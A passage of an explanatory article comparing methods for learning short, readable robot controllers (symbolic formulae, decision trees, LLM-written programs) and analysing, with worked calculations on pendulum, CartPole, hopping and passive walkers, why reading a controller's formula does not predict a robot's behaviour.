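| Pendulum swing-up on a cart | −19 | 892 | 890 | 893 |
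| LunarLander | 56 | 261 | 284 | 277 |
| Hopper | 47 | 2,122 | 2,442 | 2,744 |
| BipedalWalker | −110.8 | 311.8 | 309.4 | 314.2 |

In this later comparison, deep symbolic policy no longer ranks first. Its average rank among the ten methods is 4.625, behind the standard algorithms TD3 (2.875) and SAC (3), Guo and colleagues' own method (3.5), and an older algorithm, TRPO (4.125). Without Guo and colleagues' method, deep symbolic policy's average rank would improve only to 4.125, still behind TD3's at about 2.4.

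Ranks are also a crude summary here. On the double pendulum, deep symbolic policy comes ninth out of ten although its score is only 2 per cent below the best, because nearly every method scores almost perfectly. On Hopper, its formula scores 23 per cent below TD3, yet it comes seventh. The scores support a more modest claim than the headline, which is that a short formula does about as well as a network on seven of the eight tasks and clearly worse on Hopper. Hopper is one of only two tasks in the list that involve legs, and the formulae do well on the other, BipedalWalker.

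The seven neural algorithms all date from 2018 or earlier, and the tasks are small. So the results are good evidence that some control problems people solve with thousands of parameters don't need that many, but they are much weaker evidence about the walking robots of the last few years.

### Formulae trained like networks

Deep symbolic policy also needs a lot of simulation. It used 2 million episodes on *Pendulum*, not counting the tuning of the constants. At ten seconds each, that is about 230 days of simulated time. Guo and colleagues trained the formula itself with gradients and needed 500 episodes, or less than an hour and a half. Training with gradients requires a workaround, because the choice between operators such as sine and cosine is discrete.

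The method starts from one very large expression that contains many candidate formulae. It has layers like a neural network, but its units compute sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms, products and quotients instead of tanh, and every layer also receives the observations and the outputs of all earlier layers. The connection weights become the constants of the final formula. Each connection also has a switch that is on with some probability. Training adjusts the weights and the probabilities together, while a penalty on the sum of the probabilities turns more and more connections off. By the end, nearly all the probabilities have reached 0 or 1, and the few remaining connections make up the formula.

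A switch is either on or off, so it has no useful gradient. Guo and colleagues therefore use the *straight-through* trick, which calculates the action with the switch fully on or off but treats it as a smooth dial when working out how to improve it. The more common way to thin out a network is to penalize the size of its weights, but this also shrinks the constants that the formula needs. When Guo and colleagues replaced the switches with this penalty, the score fell from 309 to 7 on BipedalWalker and from 2,442 to 1,546 on Hopper.

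They say their method needs thousands of times fewer episodes than deep symbolic policy. That is right for the five simplest tasks (a factor of 4,000), but the factors are 400 on LunarLander, 200 on BipedalWalker and about 130 on Hopper. Their formulae are also longer, averaging 12.9 tokens per motor compared with 8.25, and 24.6 compared with 12 on Hopper. Ten researchers rated how interpretable the formulae were, from 0 (like a neural policy) to 5 (something a human could have designed). Both methods' formulae scored 5 on CartPole, but on Hopper theirs scored 2.6 and deep symbolic policy's scored 3.1.

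Guo and colleagues redefined some of the operators in these formulae to prevent numerical problems during training. Their division returns zero whenever the denominator is below 0.01, including when it is negative. For example, the formula for one of BipedalWalker's motors divides by 3.26s₂₃ − 1.45, where s₂₃ is one of the observations. At s₂₃ = 0.4 the denominator is negative, so a person working out the formula by hand would get a different action from the one the training software computes. A penalty discouraged such inputs during training and stayed very small, so the difference probably matters little in the states the robot visited. For other states, a reader needs the altered definitions as well as the formula.

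Guo and colleagues also extended the method to families of related tasks. A neural network takes the robot's recent experience as input and produces a formula to suit it. For a pole on a cart, where the motor force and pole length vary, the formula is always a constant times the pole's angle plus another constant times its angular velocity. Both constants tend to be larger when the motor is weaker or the pole longer, as one would expect. Each formula is easy to read, but the network that produces it is still hard to interpret.

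### Breeding formulae, with and without memory

Genetic programming is older than either of these methods and needs no gradient. The computer creates a population of random expression trees, scores each one in the simulator, and builds the next generation mainly from the better ones. In *crossover*, two trees swap branches, and in *mutation*, one tree changes at random, such as when a plus becomes a times. According to Guo and colleagues, earlier attempts to breed controllers this way needed the dynamics or a learned model of them, handled only simple tasks, and did worse than networks.

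de Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Dynamic Symbolic Policies with Genetic Programming*, bred formulae directly on the control task and gave some of them a memory. The balancing formula needs the rod's angular velocity. If a robot can only measure angles, no formula in the present angle alone can supply the missing velocity, but a controller that remembers past angles can estimate it. In de Vries and colleagues' controllers, the memory is a small set of extra variables, and the search finds a formula for how fast each one changes as well as a formula for the action. The computer limits each tree to a depth of seven, subtracts points for every node, and simplifies some of the trees algebraically in each generation.

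One of their tests was the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor between the links, which has to swing its tip above a certain height. Without the angular velocities, the search found no successful formula that lacked memory. The best formula with memory was

u = 1.87a₁ + cos a₂

where a₁ changes at the rate 2.06y₁, a₂ changes at the rate y₁ − 2.68, and y₁ is the measured angle of the first link. This is short, but it isn't simulatable in the sense that the balancing formula is. Someone who knows only the present angles can't work out the torque, because it depends on everything that a₁ and a₂ have accumulated since the start.

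In seven experiments on an oscillating mass, the acrobot and a chemical reactor, the best formula with memory always beat the best formula without it, and in three it also beat a neural baseline with memory. That baseline was weak, though, because it had only five memory units and de Vries and colleagues trained it by an evolutionary method, like the formulas. The search was also unreliable. Each experiment had 20 separate runs, and when the oscillator's properties varied from trial to trial, some runs produced a formula worse than any of the memoryless ones. An engineer would have to run the method many times and keep the best result, as with deep symbolic policy.

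### Trees trained directly

Decision trees, like formulae, are hard to train with gradients. For most states, slightly shifting the threshold in a test such as "is the lean above 0.2?" doesn't change the action. The older workaround is a *soft* tree, in which each test gives a probability and the policy blends the actions of all the leaves. Soft trees are hard to read, so their designers convert them into ordinary trees after training. The conversion changes the policy, and the mismatch between imitation and return appears again. In Marton and colleagues' experiments, soft trees scored −310 on *Pendulum* before the conversion and −1,343 after it.

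Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion with SYMPOL, which keeps an ordinary tree throughout training and uses the straight-through trick for every test. People can therefore read the same tree that was trained. SYMPOL trains the tree with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. During training, a neural network estimates how good each state is, but it isn't part of the controller. Training is easily disrupted, because a change to the test at the top of the tree can send most states down different paths. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, ending with 128 times as much as at the start.

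After pruning, the trees have about 50 nodes on average. They match networks on CartPole and the acrobot, and match or beat them on a set of small grid worlds. On Pendulum they score −323, far better than any distilled or converted tree but worse than the networks' −191. On LunarLander, where a return of 200 counts as a successful landing, they score −57 against the networks' 241. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships. A 50-node tree with a fixed action in each leaf has only about 26 leaves, so it can produce at most about 26 different torques. The balancing formula changes its torque smoothly with the lean, and so few fixed torques approximate it poorly.

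Putting a formula in each leaf avoids this limit, and Paleja and colleagues build their trees this way. During training, each test starts as a weighted sum of all the observations, and the computer keeps only the term with the largest weight. For example, with weights of 2 and 1, observations of 2 and 3, and a threshold of 1, the second observation drops out and the test becomes whether 2 × 2 − 1 is above zero, which it is. Each leaf selects a few observations for its formula in the same way. The straight-through trick again lets the gradient pass, so the trained tree needs no conversion.

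These trees averaged 190 on LunarLander, far above the −57 of the fixed-action trees, though the comparison is only rough because the training conditions differ. In simulated traffic, Paleja and colleagues' trees matched the baselines or beat them by up to 33 per cent, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the networks. Paleja and colleagues also tried the trees on 14 small physical cars. They prove that trees of this kind can approximate any continuous function, but the proof allows as many leaves as necessary, so it doesn't show that a tree small enough to read will be good enough.

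### Programs proposed by a language model

The most recent methods let a large language model choose the controller's form. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (Bosio and Mueller, 2024) represents the controller as a short Python program. The researchers supply a task description, a starter program that acts at random, and the scoring code. The model then receives two of the best programs so far and tries to write a better one. The computer runs the new program in a simulator, discards it if it crashes or does badly, and otherwise stores it for later prompts. Ten separate populations evolve in parallel, and periodically the best programs from the stronger populations replace the weaker ones.

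This amounts to genetic programming with a language model in place of random crossover and mutation. Randomly chosen tokens almost never make a program that runs, but the model's proposals usually look like something a programmer might write because it was trained on a great deal of human code. Bosio and Mueller used StarCoder2-Instruct, an open model with 15 billion parameters that fits on one graphics card and is much weaker than the coding models of 2026.

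Their main example is again a pendulum that has to swing up. Each run tried about 10,000 programs, and one run led to the controller that they present. With the angle measured from upright, as before, it is

u = −5θ − 0.9ω if |θ| is below 0.5, and otherwise the sign of ω

so far from the top it applies full torque in the direction in which the rod is already moving. The reward that led to this took trial and error to design, and another common outcome was a rod that spun round and round indefinitely.

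Bosio and Mueller's paper gives the first line with +5θ, which would push the rod away from upright under the paper's equations of motion. The program reverses the sign of the angle before multiplying it by 5, and they seem to have lost the minus when they rewrote the code as mathematics. Anyone who analysed the printed formula would conclude that the controller can't balance the rod, so it is safer to analyse the code that runs, even when the program is only a few lines long.

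The numbers 5, 0.9 and 0.5 are also what a programmer might try first, and nothing in the method tunes them. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) criticizes language-model search in general for relying on the model to guess the constants, which explores the possible values inefficiently and often gives poor controllers. Deep symbolic policy has the same weakness when it tunes its constants last. The paper instead has the language model choose the program's structure and a numerical optimizer tune the constants inside the search loop.

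*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) addresses another limit of the approach, which is that a single score doesn't show the language model why a program failed. Here the model also receives visual evidence of the controller's behaviour, which it uses to identify patterns of failure and target its changes. The resulting programs performed about as well as networks trained with PPO on two standard control tasks.

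## What can be learned by reading a controller's formula?

Deep symbolic policy's formula for the pendulum is a good test of this question, because it is short and it does the whole task, swinging the rod up as well as balancing it. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* gives it as

u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27

where θ is again the angle from upright, ω the angular velocity and u the torque. The analysis that follows comes from this formula and the task's dynamics, not from the paper. The dynamics are the ones in Moens's tutorial, and the environment's original source code, which *OpenAI Pendulum-v0* reprints, has the same constants. The rod's angular acceleration, α, is

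α = 15 sin θ + 3u

with the torque limited to 2 newton-metres in either direction, as before.

### Near upright

When the lean is small, sin θ is almost equal to θ and cos θ is almost 1. The formula then reduces to u ≈ −20.47θ − 3.12ω + 0.27. This is the balancing formula again, with a spring about two and a half times as stiff, a damper about one and a half times as strong, and a constant push. Putting it into the dynamics gives

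α ≈ −46.4θ − 9.36ω + 0.81

The first term pushes the rod back towards upright and the second slows it down, so the rod settles where its velocity and acceleration are both zero. This happens at θ = 0.81/46.4 = 0.0175 radians, so the rod always comes to rest one degree off vertical, on the same side, with the motor holding it there against gravity. A rod released at rest with a lean of 0.1 radians reaches this angle in about half a second and barely swings past it.

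The constant 0.27 causes this error, which lowers the return by only about 0.06 points over a whole episode. The formula's average return is −155.4, and most of that is lost while swinging up. A search that scores formulae by their return would therefore gain almost nothing by removing the error, but someone who reads the formula can see it in a minute or two.

### Swinging up

The division by cos θ makes the swing-up possible. Above the horizontal, cos θ is positive and the term −3.12ω/cos θ resists motion. Below the horizontal, cos θ is negative, so the same term pushes the rod in the direction it is already moving and adds energy to the swing. The two terms that depend only on the angle can't build up the swing, because they remove on the way down any energy they add on the way up.

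Near the bottom, if δ is the angle from hanging, the dynamics become

α ≈ −33.9δ + 9.36ω + 0.81

Near the bottom, dividing by cos θ reverses the sign of the velocity term, so any small swing grows by about a fifth at each simulator step until the motor reaches its limit. Without the division, the velocity term would resist motion everywhere, and a rod starting near the bottom would only swing around a point 23.6 degrees from hanging, where gravity balances the motor's full torque.

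The formula also sets a minimum speed for the last swing. Near the horizontal, cos θ is close to zero, so the fraction is much larger than the other terms and its sign sets the direction of the torque. Where θ is positive, sin θ is about 1 and a rising rod has a negative ω, so the bracket 13.39 + 3.12ω changes sign at a speed of 13.39/3.12, or 4.29 radians per second. The motor pushes the rod upward at full torque if it reaches the horizontal faster than that, and pushes it back down for another swing if it is slower.

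By the energy balance, a rod crossing the horizontal needs at least 3.3 radians per second to reach the top, even with the motor pushing upward all the way, so this threshold of 4.29 is sensible and leaves some margin.

### Editing the formula

An engineer who wants the rod to stand straight can delete the constant 0.27. The acceleration near the top becomes −46.4θ − 9.36ω, which is zero when the rod is upright and still, so the one-degree error disappears. Reversing the signs of θ and ω now also exactly reverses the torque, which makes the controller left-right symmetric. A rod hanging perfectly still would receive no torque and stay there, but this hardly matters because episodes start at a random angle and speed.

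Moens's network has no constant that represents such an error. If the network held the rod slightly off vertical, an engineer could straighten it by measuring the network's torque at upright and subtracting that amount from the last constant, b₄. But the engineer could not have found the fault by reading the weights, and would not know how much the left and right torques still differed elsewhere.

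Other edits are less safe than they look. To remove the remaining overshoot near the top, the engineer could use the textbook remedy for a spring with friction and raise the damping to 2√46.4, which means changing 3.12 to about 4.5. This works near upright, but the same constant sets the minimum speed at the horizontal, which falls from 4.29 to 2.98 radians per second, below the 3.3 that the rod needs. The motor would then push the rod past the horizontal on some swings that are too slow to reach the top. The engineer can predict this from the formula because the constant appears in only one place and they can trace its effect through both halves of the circle, though someone who analysed only the top would miss it.

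### Where the torque limit takes over

The constants describe the torque only when it is within the motor's limit, which is rare. For a rod at rest near the top, the formula reaches the limit at a lean of 6.3 degrees on one side and 4.8 degrees on the other, a difference caused by the 0.27 in the formula. The weaker balancing formula reaches it at 14.5 degrees. Torque also depends on speed, and an upright rod moving at 0.73 radians per second gets full torque.

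The simulator allows speeds up to 8 radians per second in either direction. Over all combinations of angle and speed in that range, the formula's torque is within the limit in only about 5 per cent. In the other 95 per cent, the motor runs at full torque and the formula determines only its direction. Multiplying all four constants by ten would not change the torque in those states, but near upright it would make the motor flip from one limit to the other at almost every step.

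The spring and damper therefore describe the controller only in the last few degrees, and elsewhere it is closer to a switch. The switch can also be read from the formula, as the minimum speed at the horizontal shows, but the reader has to find the states where the torque changes sign rather than interpret the size of each term. The torque limit does not appear in the formula. This analysis also covers only small regions around the top, the bottom and the horizontal, and Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) proved in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* that symbolic controllers for this pendulum can have motions that stay away from upright for a long time, or forever.

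### A short formula that resists reading

The same search produced formulae for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. This is the one for its first joint:

u₁ = 1.09 exp[(s₆/s₁₀) · sec(s₁s₂s₁₄/(s₁ + s₄ − s₈))] − 0.02

Each s is one of the robot's numbered observations, and sec is the secant, 1/cos. The formula has 21 tokens, so it is simulatable, and a person could work out one action in about a minute.

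We can still tell from the formula that the action never falls below −0.02, because an exponential is never negative. The motor therefore pushes this joint in only one direction. The division by s₁₀ also makes the action jump when s₁₀ changes sign, so here too the formula acts mostly as a switch. If the secant is 1 and s₆ is 0.1, an s₁₀ of 0.01 gives an action of about 24,000, which the motor's limit would reduce to full torque, while an s₁₀ of −0.01 gives −0.02.

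It is much harder to say what the switch is for. In the pendulum's formula, one could point to a spring, a damper and a constant push and work out what each does to the rod, but the secant has no such role. It is applied to the product s₁s₂s₁₄ divided by the sum s₁ + s₄ − s₈, so s₁ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The sum has no constants to convert units, so if its observations are, say, a height, a speed and an angle, the total has no physical meaning. If any one of s₁, s₂ and s₁₄ is always zero, as a sideways measurement might be on a robot that moves in a plane, the secant is always 1 and the formula shrinks to 1.09 exp(s₆/s₁₀) − 0.02. A reader can't tell whether this happens without running the robot and recording its observations.

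Anchoring also makes this formula harder to interpret, because it replaces the network one joint at a time. The first joint's formula was scored while the network still moved the other joints, and its score depended on how they moved, so their behavior is part of the explanation for the formula.

The search did not reward formulas whose parts correspond to parts of the body. The pendulum has one joint and three observations, so even a search that ignores physical meaning will probably combine the observations in a way that makes physical sense. In Hopper, many more formulas can score well without making physical sense.

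### A law designed from a model of the body

Engineers controlled real hopping machines with a formula decades before these searches. Marc Raibert and his colleagues began building such machines in the early 1980s, first at Carnegie Mellon University and then at MIT. Their first one had a body and a single springy leg, so it had to keep hopping to stay up. In flight it can't change its forward speed, because it has nothing to push against. It can only choose where to put its foot down next. Raibert, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, give the rule for this as

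x = vT/2 + k(v − v_d)

where x is the distance from the body's centre of gravity forward to the foot, v the forward speed, v_d the desired speed, T the predicted time that the foot will spend on the ground, and k a constant that the engineer chooses.

The first term comes from a symmetry. While the foot is on the ground, the body travels about vT. If the foot lands half that distance ahead, the body slows down during the first half of the contact, when it is behind the foot, and speeds up by the same amount during the second half, when it is in front, so it leaves the ground as fast as it arrived. Raibert and colleagues call this foot position the neutral point. The second term moves the foot away from the neutral point to correct the speed. A foot placed further forward brakes the body for longer, so a robot that is going too fast should step further ahead, and the term has a positive sign.

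Suppose, for example, that the robot moves at 2 metres per second, the contact lasts 0.15 seconds and k is 0.05 seconds. The neutral point is 0.15 metres ahead. If the desired speed is 1.5 metres per second, the second term adds 0.025 metres, and the foot lands 0.175 metres ahead. The units are consistent because T/2 and k are both times, and a time multiplied by a speed is a distance.

T, the duration of the upcoming contact, is the only quantity that the robot can't measure in time. The controller uses the duration of the previous contact instead, so a reader can predict that the law will be least accurate when one hop differs a lot from the last.

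Foot placement is one of three controllers on the robot. A second adds leg thrust at each bounce, and the hopping settles at the height where the added energy equals the energy lost. The third keeps the body level with a torque at the hip while the foot is on the ground, and its formula has the same spring and damper terms as the balancing formula for the pendulum. A short program tracks the phase of the hop and switches the three controllers on and off. A reader needs to know all of this, as well as the foot-placement formula, to understand the robot.

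The law's link to a model also helps show where else the law should work. In most two-legged running, only one leg is on the ground at a time, so Raibert and colleagues applied the same three controllers to whichever leg was about to land and kept the other leg short and out of the way. The two-legged machine, held in a vertical plane by a mechanism, reached 5.9 metres per second and ran up and down a short flight of stairs. They also extended the method to a four-legged machine that trotted, paced and bounded. No one could argue similarly for moving the Hopper formula to another robot, because it isn't known which features of the simulated body the formula depends on.

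Even so, the law's effect differs slightly from what its formula suggests. Schwind and Koditschek (1995), in *Control of forward velocity for a simplified planar hopping robot*, analysed a version of it on a hopper with all its mass at one point, a weightless leg and no energy losses. They derived the Poincaré map from the top of one hop to the top of the next, and found that hops repeat exactly when the leg's angles at landing and take-off mirror each other, as Raibert's symmetry argument requires. But under the law, the hopper settled at a forward speed close to the desired one but not equal to it.

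The formula suggests why. In a steady gait the foot must land at the true neutral point. If the estimate of that point is wrong by a distance e, the second term has to make up the difference, which requires a speed error of e/k. With k at 0.05 seconds, a 5-millimetre error in the estimate leaves the robot 0.1 metres per second off its desired speed. This is the same kind of fault as the pendulum's one-degree lean, but here the error comes from the approximation, so deleting a constant cannot fix it. A larger k would reduce the speed error but make the robot react more strongly at every step.

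Schwind and Koditschek tried a more exact law, which finds the leg angle by solving an equation numerically before each landing. In simulation it reached the desired speed, and did so from a wider range of starting states. It also needs much more sensing and computation, and they asked whether the improvement justified this. The law is also harder to understand, because the angle comes from a numerical solution instead of two terms that anyone can interpret.

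### Learning a readable model of a four-legged robot

Raibert's law can be read because a hopping machine is simple enough to reason about. A four-legged robot such as the Unitree Go1 is more complex, with 12 joint angles and 6 numbers for the position and tilt of its body. Engineers usually simplify it to a model they design by hand, such as a single mass on a springy leg. Buriani, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic learning of interpretable reduced-order models for jumping quadruped robots*, instead learned the model from recordings of jumps, which produced a formula for the robot's body rather than its controller.

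The method has two stages. The first compresses the 18 numbers into a few by taking weighted sums of them. Because the compression is linear, the same weights turn the robot's velocities into the velocities of the compressed coordinates, which a nonlinear compression would not allow. The second stage uses a form of symbolic regression called SINDy, which fits a constant to the data for each term in a list of candidates and drives most of the constants to zero, leaving only a few terms. Buriani and colleagues did this separately for the phases when the feet are on the ground and the phases when the robot is in the air.

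For simulated Go1 jumps in which all four feet take off together, they used two compressed coordinates. Let v₁ and v₂ be the coordinates' velocities, a₁ and a₂ their accelerations, and ν₁ and ν₂ the compressed forces and torques. On the ground the learned model is

a₁ = 0.36 − 0.16v₁ − 0.91v₂ − 0.75 sin v₁ + 0.11ν₁ − 0.05ν₂

a₂ = −0.16 − 0.23v₁ − 0.75v₂ − 0.96 sin v₂ + 0.14ν₂

and in the air it is

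a₁ = 0.29 − 1.22v₁ − 1.00 sin v₁ + 51.05ν₁

a₂ = 0.42v₁ + 0.52 sin v₁

Buriani and colleagues interpret the constants as something like gravity, the velocity terms as damping, the ν terms as the effect of the motors, and the sines as smooth corrections for changes of posture and contact. The compression weights show that the two coordinates mostly follow the forward and vertical position of the centre of mass. But Buriani and colleagues note that the coordinates are not explicit physical variables, which limits how far this interpretation can go.

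A body in the air falls with constant acceleration and only slight damping from air resistance, and the hand-made model that Buriani and colleagues used as a baseline has this form in flight. The learned flight equations have velocity terms in both lines and a constant in only one, so neither line describes a falling mass. They may describe two particular mixtures of body position and joint angles well, but a reader who took the constant as gravity and the velocity terms as damping would get the physics of flight wrong.

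The equations predicted motion better than the baseline, which was a mass on a springy leg with added motor forces. On the simulated Go1, the average error fell from 5.7 to 1.6 centimetres in the forward direction and from 9.5 to 4.0 centimetres in height. On a real Go1, with 12 jumps for training and one for testing, the errors were about 8 centimetres in each direction over a whole jump, and about a millimetre when the model restarted from the true state every tenth of a second. Predictions were much worse for some joint angles, with an average error of 0.65 radians over the whole jump for one rear-leg joint.

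The equations printed above are also not the ones used in the hardware test, which had four compressed coordinates. When Buriani and colleagues weighed accuracy against the number of terms, the best compromise was between four and six coordinates, so the printed model is smaller than the one they would recommend.

They have not yet used any of these models to control a robot. The jumps in their data came from existing controllers, and they plan to use the learned equations inside a controller in future work. An engineer using the equations this way could try to work out a control law from a simple model of the body, as Raibert did, but would first have to find out what the compressed coordinates mean.

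## Why does reading the formula not tell you how the robot will behave?

Raibert's foot-placement law and the swing-up formula for the pendulum both made sense only next to a model of the machine. The reason is general, and it fits into a short argument:

1. A robot's behaviour is the series of states it passes through, whether that series ends in standing, walking or falling.
2. The closed loop s′ = f(s, π(s)) produces that series, and the policy π is only half of it.
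3. A formula for π contains no information about f, which covers the body, the ground, the motor's limits, the delay between a measurement and the action, and how often the controller acts.
4. Even a short f and a short π can produce complicated motion when the robot goes round the loop many times.

The pendulum illustrated the first three premises, since the formula that balances one rod lets a longer rod fall. If premise 4 is also true, even the formula and the equations of the body together won't always be enough to predict how the robot will behave.

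The abstract of *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* presents transparency and "predictable behavior" as joint benefits of short formulae. On this argument, a formula can be transparent without making behavior predictable, and Landajuela and colleagues' own formula for CartPole is an example.

### A pole that stays up on a cart that drifts away

In CartPole, a motor pushes a cart along a straight track to balance a pole that pivots on top of it. Let x be the cart's position, v its speed, θ the pole's lean from upright and ω the pole's angular velocity. Deep symbolic policy found the law

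a = 10θ + ω

where a is the push, as a fraction of the motor's full force. The cart moves towards the side to which the pole is leaning, as a person does when balancing a broom on one hand.

Landajuela and colleagues also analysed the closed loop under this law and found the eigenvalues −29.61, −14.3, 0 and 0 near upright. A small deviation from an equilibrium is normally a sum of parts that each change in proportion to e^(λt), where the eigenvalue λ is that part's growth rate. Parts with a negative λ die out, and parts with a positive λ grow. They inferred from these eigenvalues that upright is a stable equilibrium, citing the Hartman–Grobman theorem. This theorem allows an engineer to judge the true system near an equilibrium by its linear approximation, but only if no eigenvalue has a zero real part. It does not apply here because two of the four eigenvalues are zero.

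The calculation that follows is not in the paper. It uses the code that Danforth published for a version of CartPole with a continuous force. The cart has a mass of 1, the pole has a mass of 0.1 and a half-length of 0.5, gravity is 9.8, and the motor's full force is 30. For small leans, sin θ is almost θ and products of small quantities are negligible, which leaves

α = 15.78θ − 43.90a

β = 29.27a − 0.72θ

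where α is the pole's angular acceleration and β the cart's acceleration. Putting the law into the first line gives α = −423.2θ − 43.9ω, a stiff spring with a strong damper. Its eigenvalues solve λ² + 43.9λ + 423.2 = 0 and come to −14.3 and −29.6, the same as the published ones. A different full force would give different numbers, so Landajuela and colleagues very probably used this version of the task.

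The two zeros come from the cart. Neither x nor v appears in the law or in the two equations above, so nothing in the closed loop corrects them. If the pole is exactly upright and still on a cart moving at one millimetre per second, the formula gives a = 0, no force acts, and the cart keeps moving at that speed until the track ends. The upright state is therefore not stable, because even the slightest push to the cart moves the system away from it.

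A leaning pole sets the cart moving too. Eliminating a from the two equations gives

β = 9.8θ − 0.667α

which holds for any controller, since the push has dropped out. Adding up both sides over time, the cart's total change of speed is 9.8 times the pole's accumulated lean (the area under the curve of θ against time), minus 0.667 times the change in ω. If the pole starts at rest and ends at rest, the second part is zero. With a starting lean of 0.05 radians, the accumulated lean under this law is 43.9 × 0.05 / 423.2, or 0.0052, and the cart ends up moving at 0.051 metres per second for ever. For a general start, the final speed is v + 1.017θ + 0.69ω, with all three taken at the start.

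Tuning the constants on θ and ω would not fix this. For any values that keep the pole up, the pole's lean after a start at rest, added up over time, has the same sign as its starting lean, so the cart always leaves in that direction. To bring the cart to rest, the controller has to let the pole lean the other way for a while, which requires the cart's speed as an input.

The return hardly reflects the drift. Danforth's code gives one point per step of 0.02 seconds, so the formula's score of 1,000 corresponds to 20 seconds. In that time a cart that started with the 0.05 lean travels about 1.05 metres, and it would need about 47 seconds to reach the end of the track, 2.4 metres from the centre. Each episode starts with all four state variables chosen at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and by the same linear equations only about one start in 450 would run off the track within 1,000 steps. Even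 those episodes would last more than 850 steps, so the average return would still round to 1,000. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the standard version of the task, episodes stop after 500 steps, so by the same equations no start would run off the track.

The formula does stabilise the pole. The equation for the pole does not involve the cart, both of its eigenvalues are well below zero, and the Hartman–Grobman theorem applies to the pole's two variables taken alone. If the job is to keep a pole up for 20 seconds, the formula does it about as well as anything could. The mistake was to extend a conclusion about the pole to the whole system. A reader could have caught it by noticing that x and v are missing from the formula. This is an advantage of formulae, since a network with four inputs doesn't show at a glance which of them it ignores.

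### Repairs, friction and delay

Reading is less help with the repair. Adding the cart's position and speed to the law works if the constants are, for example,

a = 10θ + ω + 0.5x + 0.5v

and then the cart returns to the centre in about 15 seconds. But the new terms seem to have the wrong sign. When the cart is to the right of the centre, 0.5x pushes it further to the right. An engineer who read this term as a spring would conclude that it drives the cart off the track and would reverse it. With −0.5x and −0.5v, however, the cart's distance from the centre more than doubles every second. The positive signs work because a push to the right tips the pole to the left, and the two pole terms then drive the cart left to catch it. The effect of the term on the cart is the opposite of what the term does at that moment, and only the equations of the body show this.

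Drag on a real track makes the cart's drift worse under the original two-term law, although one would expect drag to stop it and the formula itself is unchanged. To keep moving against the drag, the cart needs a steady push. The formula produces a steady push only when the pole has a steady lean, and a pole with a steady lean stays up only if the cart keeps accelerating. With a drag of 1 newton for each metre per second of speed, the cart's speed doubles about every 20 seconds.

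Timing also affects whether the law balances the pole. In the linear equations, if the law acts continuously but its measurements arrive late, a delay of about 30 milliseconds makes the pole oscillate in growing swings. If there is no delay but the controller holds each action until the next one, the limit is about 46 milliseconds between actions. The law therefore balances the pole when a computer evaluates it 50 times a second but fails at 20 times a second. The formula includes neither the delay nor the evaluation rate, just as the pendulum's formula did not include its torque limit.

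This was easy to work out because CartPole has four state variables and smooth dynamics that fit on two lines. On a legged robot, f also includes the contact between the feet and the ground.

### Walking without a controller

The shortest controller, u = 0, has no constants and is as transparent as a policy can be by any measure of size. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes two-legged machines that walk under it. On a shallow slope, they settle into a steady gait quite like human walking, with no active control and no energy supply other than gravity. Their behavior comes entirely from their dynamics, f.

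Even a robot's builders may not be able to predict how it will behave. In *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still*, Coleman and Ruina (1997) describe a two-legged toy they built that walks stably downhill but falls over in every standing position. They based its design loosely on simulations, which did not predict that it would walk stably.

The behaviour of a passive walker can be surprising on paper too, where the model is exact. Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues (2014), in *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking*, studied the simplest version, which Garcia and colleagues introduced in 1998. It has two stiff legs of equal length, a frictionless hinge at the hip, a large mass at the hip and tiny masses at the feet. The slope has an angle of γ radians. One leg stands on the ground while the other swings. Let θ₁ be the angle of the standing leg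 from a line at right angles to the slope, θ₂ the angle between the legs, ω₁ the standing leg's angular velocity, and α₁ and α₂ the accelerations of the two angles. Then

α₁ = sin(θ₁ − γ)

α₂ = (1 − cos θ₂)α₁ + ω₁² sin θ₂ − sin(θ₂ − θ₁ + γ)

with time in units of about 0.32 seconds for a leg one metre long. The first line is an inverted pendulum that topples over its foot, and the second is the other leg swinging from the moving hip.

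The swinging foot lands when θ₂ = 2θ₁. The stiff legs would also scrape the ground as they pass each other, but the model leaves this out. The landing is a collision without bounce or slip. The legs then swap roles, and the angular velocity of the new standing leg is cos 2θ₁ times that of the old one, so the walker loses some speed at every step. On a steady walk, gravity restores exactly the speed lost in the collisions.

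The slope γ is the only number that anyone can change in this model. Obayashi and colleagues, following Garcia's group, report how the gait depends on it:

| Slope in radians | Drop per metre | Gait |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.015 | Up to 1.5 cm | Every step is the same |
| 0.016 | 1.6 cm | Two different steps alternate |
| 0.0178 | 1.78 cm | The pattern repeats after four steps |
| 0.019 | 1.9 cm | Chaotic, with no repeating pattern |
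| Slightly steeper | | No lasting gait |

At a slope of 0.016 the walker limps, stepping differently on the left and right although its legs are identical. Mathematicians call this change *period doubling* because the motion now takes twice as many steps to repeat. As the slope steepens, further doublings follow at smaller and smaller increases until the steps never repeat, and then the walker falls. The walker goes from a regular gait to falling with an extra drop of four millimetres per metre, which is less than many real floors vary.

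Obayashi and colleagues traced the cause of the sudden fall. In the chaotic range, the walker's steps vary within a limited region of states. This region grows with the slope until it touches the edge of the basin of attraction. Beyond that slope, a step eventually lands outside the basin and the walker falls.

Period doubling doesn't need legs or complicated equations. *Universal Dynamics of Damped-Driven Systems* (2022) discusses walkers among many systems that gain and lose energy in each cycle, and relates them to the logistic map, a rule of one line:

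next x = r · x · (1 − x)

Repeatedly applying the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), settles at 0.643 when r = 2.8, alternates between 0.513 and 0.799 when r = 3.2, and never settles when r = 3.9. The formula is simple to read, but these three outcomes are hard to predict by looking at it. The same paper reports that the slopes at which a walker's period doubles follow the Feigenbaum constant, so the ratio of each gap between doublings to the next approaches about 4.67, as it does in the logistic map and many unrelated systems.

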